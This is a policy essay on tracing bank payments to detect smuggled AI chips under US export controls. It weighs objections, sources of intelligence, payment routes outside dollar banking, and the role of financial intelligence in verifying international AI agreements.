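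Maria Shagina, a sanctions researcher, doubts that shifting the work to banks would reduce violations. In *Why can't the West stop supplying technology for Russian weapons* (2023), she observed that Russia had increased its weapons production despite Western controls. Kellerman's *Chasing the Smugglers* quotes her view that banks lack technical expertise on weapons components and that their software is "notoriously bad at identifying dual-use goods". Practitioners share this worry. In Global Trade Review's *US puts banks in crosshairs of export control regime*, the trade specialist Alberto Almaraz complains that banks must now work out from descriptions of goods whether export controls cover them.

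This objection is weaker for AI chips than for the weapons parts Shagina had in mind. A bank doesn't need an engineer to recognise a large payment to a maker of AI servers. But the same companies sell ordinary servers that need no licence, and the payment message seldom names the model, so the bank would still have to ask the seller which servers were ordered.

Kellerman thinks Shagina understates the problem and describes a day in the life of a compliance officer at a fictional medium-sized bank. The bank is hundreds of customer reviews behind, its software cannot read blurry trade documents, and its list of dual-use goods is out of date. When analysts ask about a strange payment, the staff who look after the client blame "market conditions", and managers press the analysts to close the alert. Kellerman adds that regulators have fined many real banks for inadequate controls. BNP Paribas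 paid $8.9 billion, partly for deliberately hiding the involvement of sanctioned customers. The fine on Bank of America that Meizlish reported in October 2026 shows that large, well-resourced banks can have poor controls too.

One reply is that only a few banks, rather than thousands, would need to become competent at tracing chip payments, because payments to the main server makers end up at the banks those companies use. BIS could give those banks detailed instructions and a person to call. This would cover the largest purchases but do less about small resellers, which can bank anywhere and may themselves be part of the scheme.

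Kellerman also expects more defensive reports, though a change in American supervision may reduce this risk. Morrison Foerster describes proposals under which bank supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures rather than minor technical ones. A bank would then have less to fear from missing one suspicious payment. But the change could lead banks to neglect export controls, unless FinCEN makes them a priority.

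Kellerman would rather policymakers chose more carefully whom they ask, and mentions a proposal to use marine insurers, who may know more than banks about a ship's cargo. That could work for machine tools, but chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air, as Hsu's did, so marine insurers would miss many of them.

Banks may also respond to new duties by dropping customers. RUSI's *How Export Controls Endanger the West’s Military Technology Advantage*, a 2025 commentary by Catherine Woods, argues that the BIS guidance is voluntary only in name, because a bank that ignores it will look bad if it later handles an illegal payment. Woods notes that smaller companies make up 73% of the American defence industrial base, so closing their accounts could harm the advantage that export controls are meant to protect. She wants BIS to pause the guidance and consult the banks first. BIS can answer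 that it asks only for checks in proportion to risk, but a small server dealer in Singapore or Penang would probably still be among the first to lose its account.

#### Giving banks better information

Several of these objections would matter less if governments told banks what to look for. They could, for example, publish an official list of industry codes for restricted goods, as the RUSI commentary *Decoding Sanctions* proposes. For one type of semiconductor device, the codes are 2610 for manufacturers and 4652 for wholesalers. According to the commentary, no sanctions authority is known to have published such a list, so each bank has to make its own. *Decoding Sanctions* also suggests that governments add an industry code when they sanction a company, which would help banks find similar firms.

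Industry codes alone wouldn't have picked out Janford Realtor or the shipping companies in the EarthMade case, because none of them was in the electronics business. A bank could instead look for large payments to server makers from customers whose codes have nothing to do with computing. That would have been a good test in those cases, but it wouldn't catch a real AI company buying for someone else.

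The licensing rule of November 2026 allows a more precise check, because BIS now has applications naming the users of advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. If BIS told the sellers' banks which buyers had licences, the banks could flag payments from any other company in those countries, unless the chips were for an American user. BIS would have to overcome its reluctance to confirm licences to third parties, and the buyers could object that it was disclosing their business plans. Smugglers would also have more reason to claim that their chips were for an American user.

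Grunewald and Fist would go further and require companies to notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer a controlled chip. Matching the notifications with payments would reveal unreported sales. It could also show that a company had paid for 2,000 servers but reported receiving 1,500.

#### Intelligence support

CNAS researchers want intelligence agencies to supply information that banks cannot. Grunewald and Fist suggest that American intelligence agencies make export-control enforcement a top collection priority and that a joint team bring together intelligence analysts and Commerce Department staff. Lawfare's *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025), which CNAS also published, calls for intelligence staff to work alongside BIS's lawyers and engineers. It finds that the two sides already cooperate case by case, and that policy disagreements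 within the government limit regular cooperation more than technical problems do. BIS also needs more secure offices and classified workstations to receive the intelligence.

Prosecutors can rarely use secret intelligence in court, but investigators need only a name to search bank records. If an intercepted message revealed that a Thai company was buying for a Chinese laboratory, investigators could subpoena the company's payment records and build a case from those without disclosing the message. However, an intelligence agency may prefer to keep watching the company, as Western agencies did with Khan, rather than pass the name to BIS.

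Rewards for informants could produce leads too. Grunewald and Fist recommend a programme like that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has helped to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Warehouse workers, accountants and sales staff often know where servers are really going. The chip cases whose origins are publicly known began with tips, so paying for more tips would probably uncover new schemes more effectively than asking banks to examine more payments. Investigators could then use bank records to check whether a tip was true.

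### Payment routes outside dollar banking

Published reports on these routes mostly concern Iran and Russia and contain little about chips. Iran's oil customers, for example, mostly pay in yuan, which exchange houses later convert. If a chip buyer funded a front company this way, American payment records would begin with the front company and contain nothing about the buyer.

Paying the chip seller itself in yuan would hide more, but an American server maker has little reason to accept yuan. Yuan payments are more likely in resales inside China, where the buyer, broker and seller can all use Chinese banks and American investigators cannot easily trace the money.

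Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies whose issuers try to keep each coin at a fixed value, such as one dollar. Stablecoin payments tend to reach the banking system when somebody exchanges the coins for ordinary money, and American authorities are concentrating on that point. PYMNTS's *How Better Payment Details Help Banks Screen Crypto Exposure* (2026) reports that they are targeting the firms that move money for sanctioned cryptocurrency exchanges. Federal examiners have described how a bank can find out whether a foreign bank that holds an account with it lets other institutions use that account. Without that check, a payment from a sanctioned exchange could look like one from an ordinary foreign bank. None of the published chip prosecutions involves a purchase in stablecoins, but several don't specify how the buyer paid.

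A parent company can also lend money to a foreign subsidiary, which then buys servers in its own name. Such transactions are normal, and the payment would look the same whether the servers stayed where they were or later went to China. Epoch AI assumes that intermediaries handle between 57% and 96% of smuggled chips, with a median of 82%, and that the users arrange the rest themselves. It notes that journalists can interview grey-market sellers, who need to attract customers, but have difficulty learning about a scheme inside one company.

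Banks may have a slight advantage here, because their files often identify a subsidiary's parent. Under the November 2026 rule, exports of sufficiently advanced chips to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese group need a licence. A bank that knows the parent is Chinese therefore has a reason to ask to see the licence, without guessing whether the servers will leave Malaysia.

### What tracing could add to an AI agreement

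So far the rules have been American ones that China doesn't accept. If governments agreed to limit the development of advanced AI, each would want to know whether the others were secretly buying chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists financial intelligence among ten ways to check. Banks would flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and watch payments to known chip makers, and governments would compare the results with customs data. The paper classes this as a "national technical means", a method that one country can use to check another without its consent. It names shell companies as the obvious way to evade this monitoring.

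Wasil and colleagues cite as a precedent a single suspicious activity report from a bank that led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme in the early 2010s and the seizure of more than $100 million. But the people who paid those bribes didn't control a central bank or an intelligence service, as a government breaking an AI agreement would.

Later work has given the idea little attention. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and found financial intelligence in only two: the paper by Wasil and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart (2025), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Scher and Thiergart also suggest a different use for private financial data, which is to combine it with other economic evidence to detect whether a country is earning large returns from AI and automation that might not match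 its declarations. They consider such monitoring feasible within one or two years, but it would reveal a violation only after the AI systems were in use.

Payment records could be most useful when an agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that governments could track new chips from the factory, because few factories make them, but would first have to find the millions already in use. They report that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Records of old payments to server makers could identify some of the first buyers, who could then say where the chips had gone. American banks generally have to keep these records for five years, which covers most of the chips that would still matter.

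Payment records could also help find data centres too small for satellites to detect reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten put that limit at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, which would cost $350 million at $35,000 each. A hidden site with 1,000 chips might look like any other warehouse from above, but its chips would still have cost about $35 million. A bank could see a payment of that size, though it would be one of many similar lawful purchases.

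#### Who would hold the records

Payment tracing would reveal more to the United States about China's purchases than to China about American ones. American banks handle many of China's dollar purchases, but when an American company buys American servers, it pays through domestic banks, and the payment leaves no record in China. China would have to use other methods to check the United States, and might object to giving weight to evidence that only its rival could collect.

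An international body could hold records from both the United States and China, but only if both agreed to supply them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) drafts a treaty that would set up a technical body while letting each country verify compliance independently. The body would share everything it learned with both governments. The draft doesn't depend on either government opening its bank files to the other.

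*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) explains that national intelligence agencies would probably do most of the spying, because they have decades of experience and because states would be taking a new risk if they allowed an international agency to spy. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. Countries with weak intelligence services could rely on countries with stronger ones, but they would then have to trust what those countries chose to tell them.

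Existing law could also restrict payment tracing. For example, the US Treasury could not search its SWIFT data for hidden chip purchases unless the European Union agreed to lift the rule that limits searches to terrorism investigations.

#### Whether the other side could see the evidence

Payment records are harder for a government to share than satellite photographs, which reveal little about its methods beyond the quality of its camera. The records contain the names of innocent customers, and American law keeps suspicious activity reports confidential. Showing China a transfer from one of its front companies would also tell it which account the Americans had found, and it would use a different one for the next purchase.

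China could also dispute what the record means. A payment of $35 million to a server maker proves that a company bought something, but not where the servers are or whether a government ordered them. Inspectors who found 1,000 undeclared chips in a building would have much better evidence. The United States could therefore use the payment to decide where to request an inspection, and show other governments only the results. This would work only if the agreement allowed inspections at short notice, as several proposals do.

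Arms-control treaties have protected satellites by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's national technical means, and the draft by Scher and colleagues borrows that language. What would count as interference is less clear for payments. Falsifying a bank message might qualify, but a government could defend a switch from dollars to yuan as an ordinary commercial decision. To keep chip purchases visible, negotiators would have to write a separate rule, such as one requiring sellers to report every large sale to the technical body, whatever the currency.

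#### What a state buyer could avoid

A government has choices that Hsu didn't have. It can order its banks to lend to a front company and to refuse foreign requests for their files. It can buy through a large company with a good reason to own servers. It may also be able to avoid foreign payments entirely by taking chips from a lawful data centre or ordering them from domestic factories. Wasil and colleagues list domestic production as a way to evade customs checks, and it would defeat payment tracing too.

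A foreign supplier is harder to avoid while domestic chips are worse or scarce. Grunewald and Fist counted 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025, of which only two were trained on Chinese chips. As long as that preference lasts, a state that wants a large secret cluster of the best chips has to get money to a seller outside its control, and that seller has its own records of what it sold and who paid.
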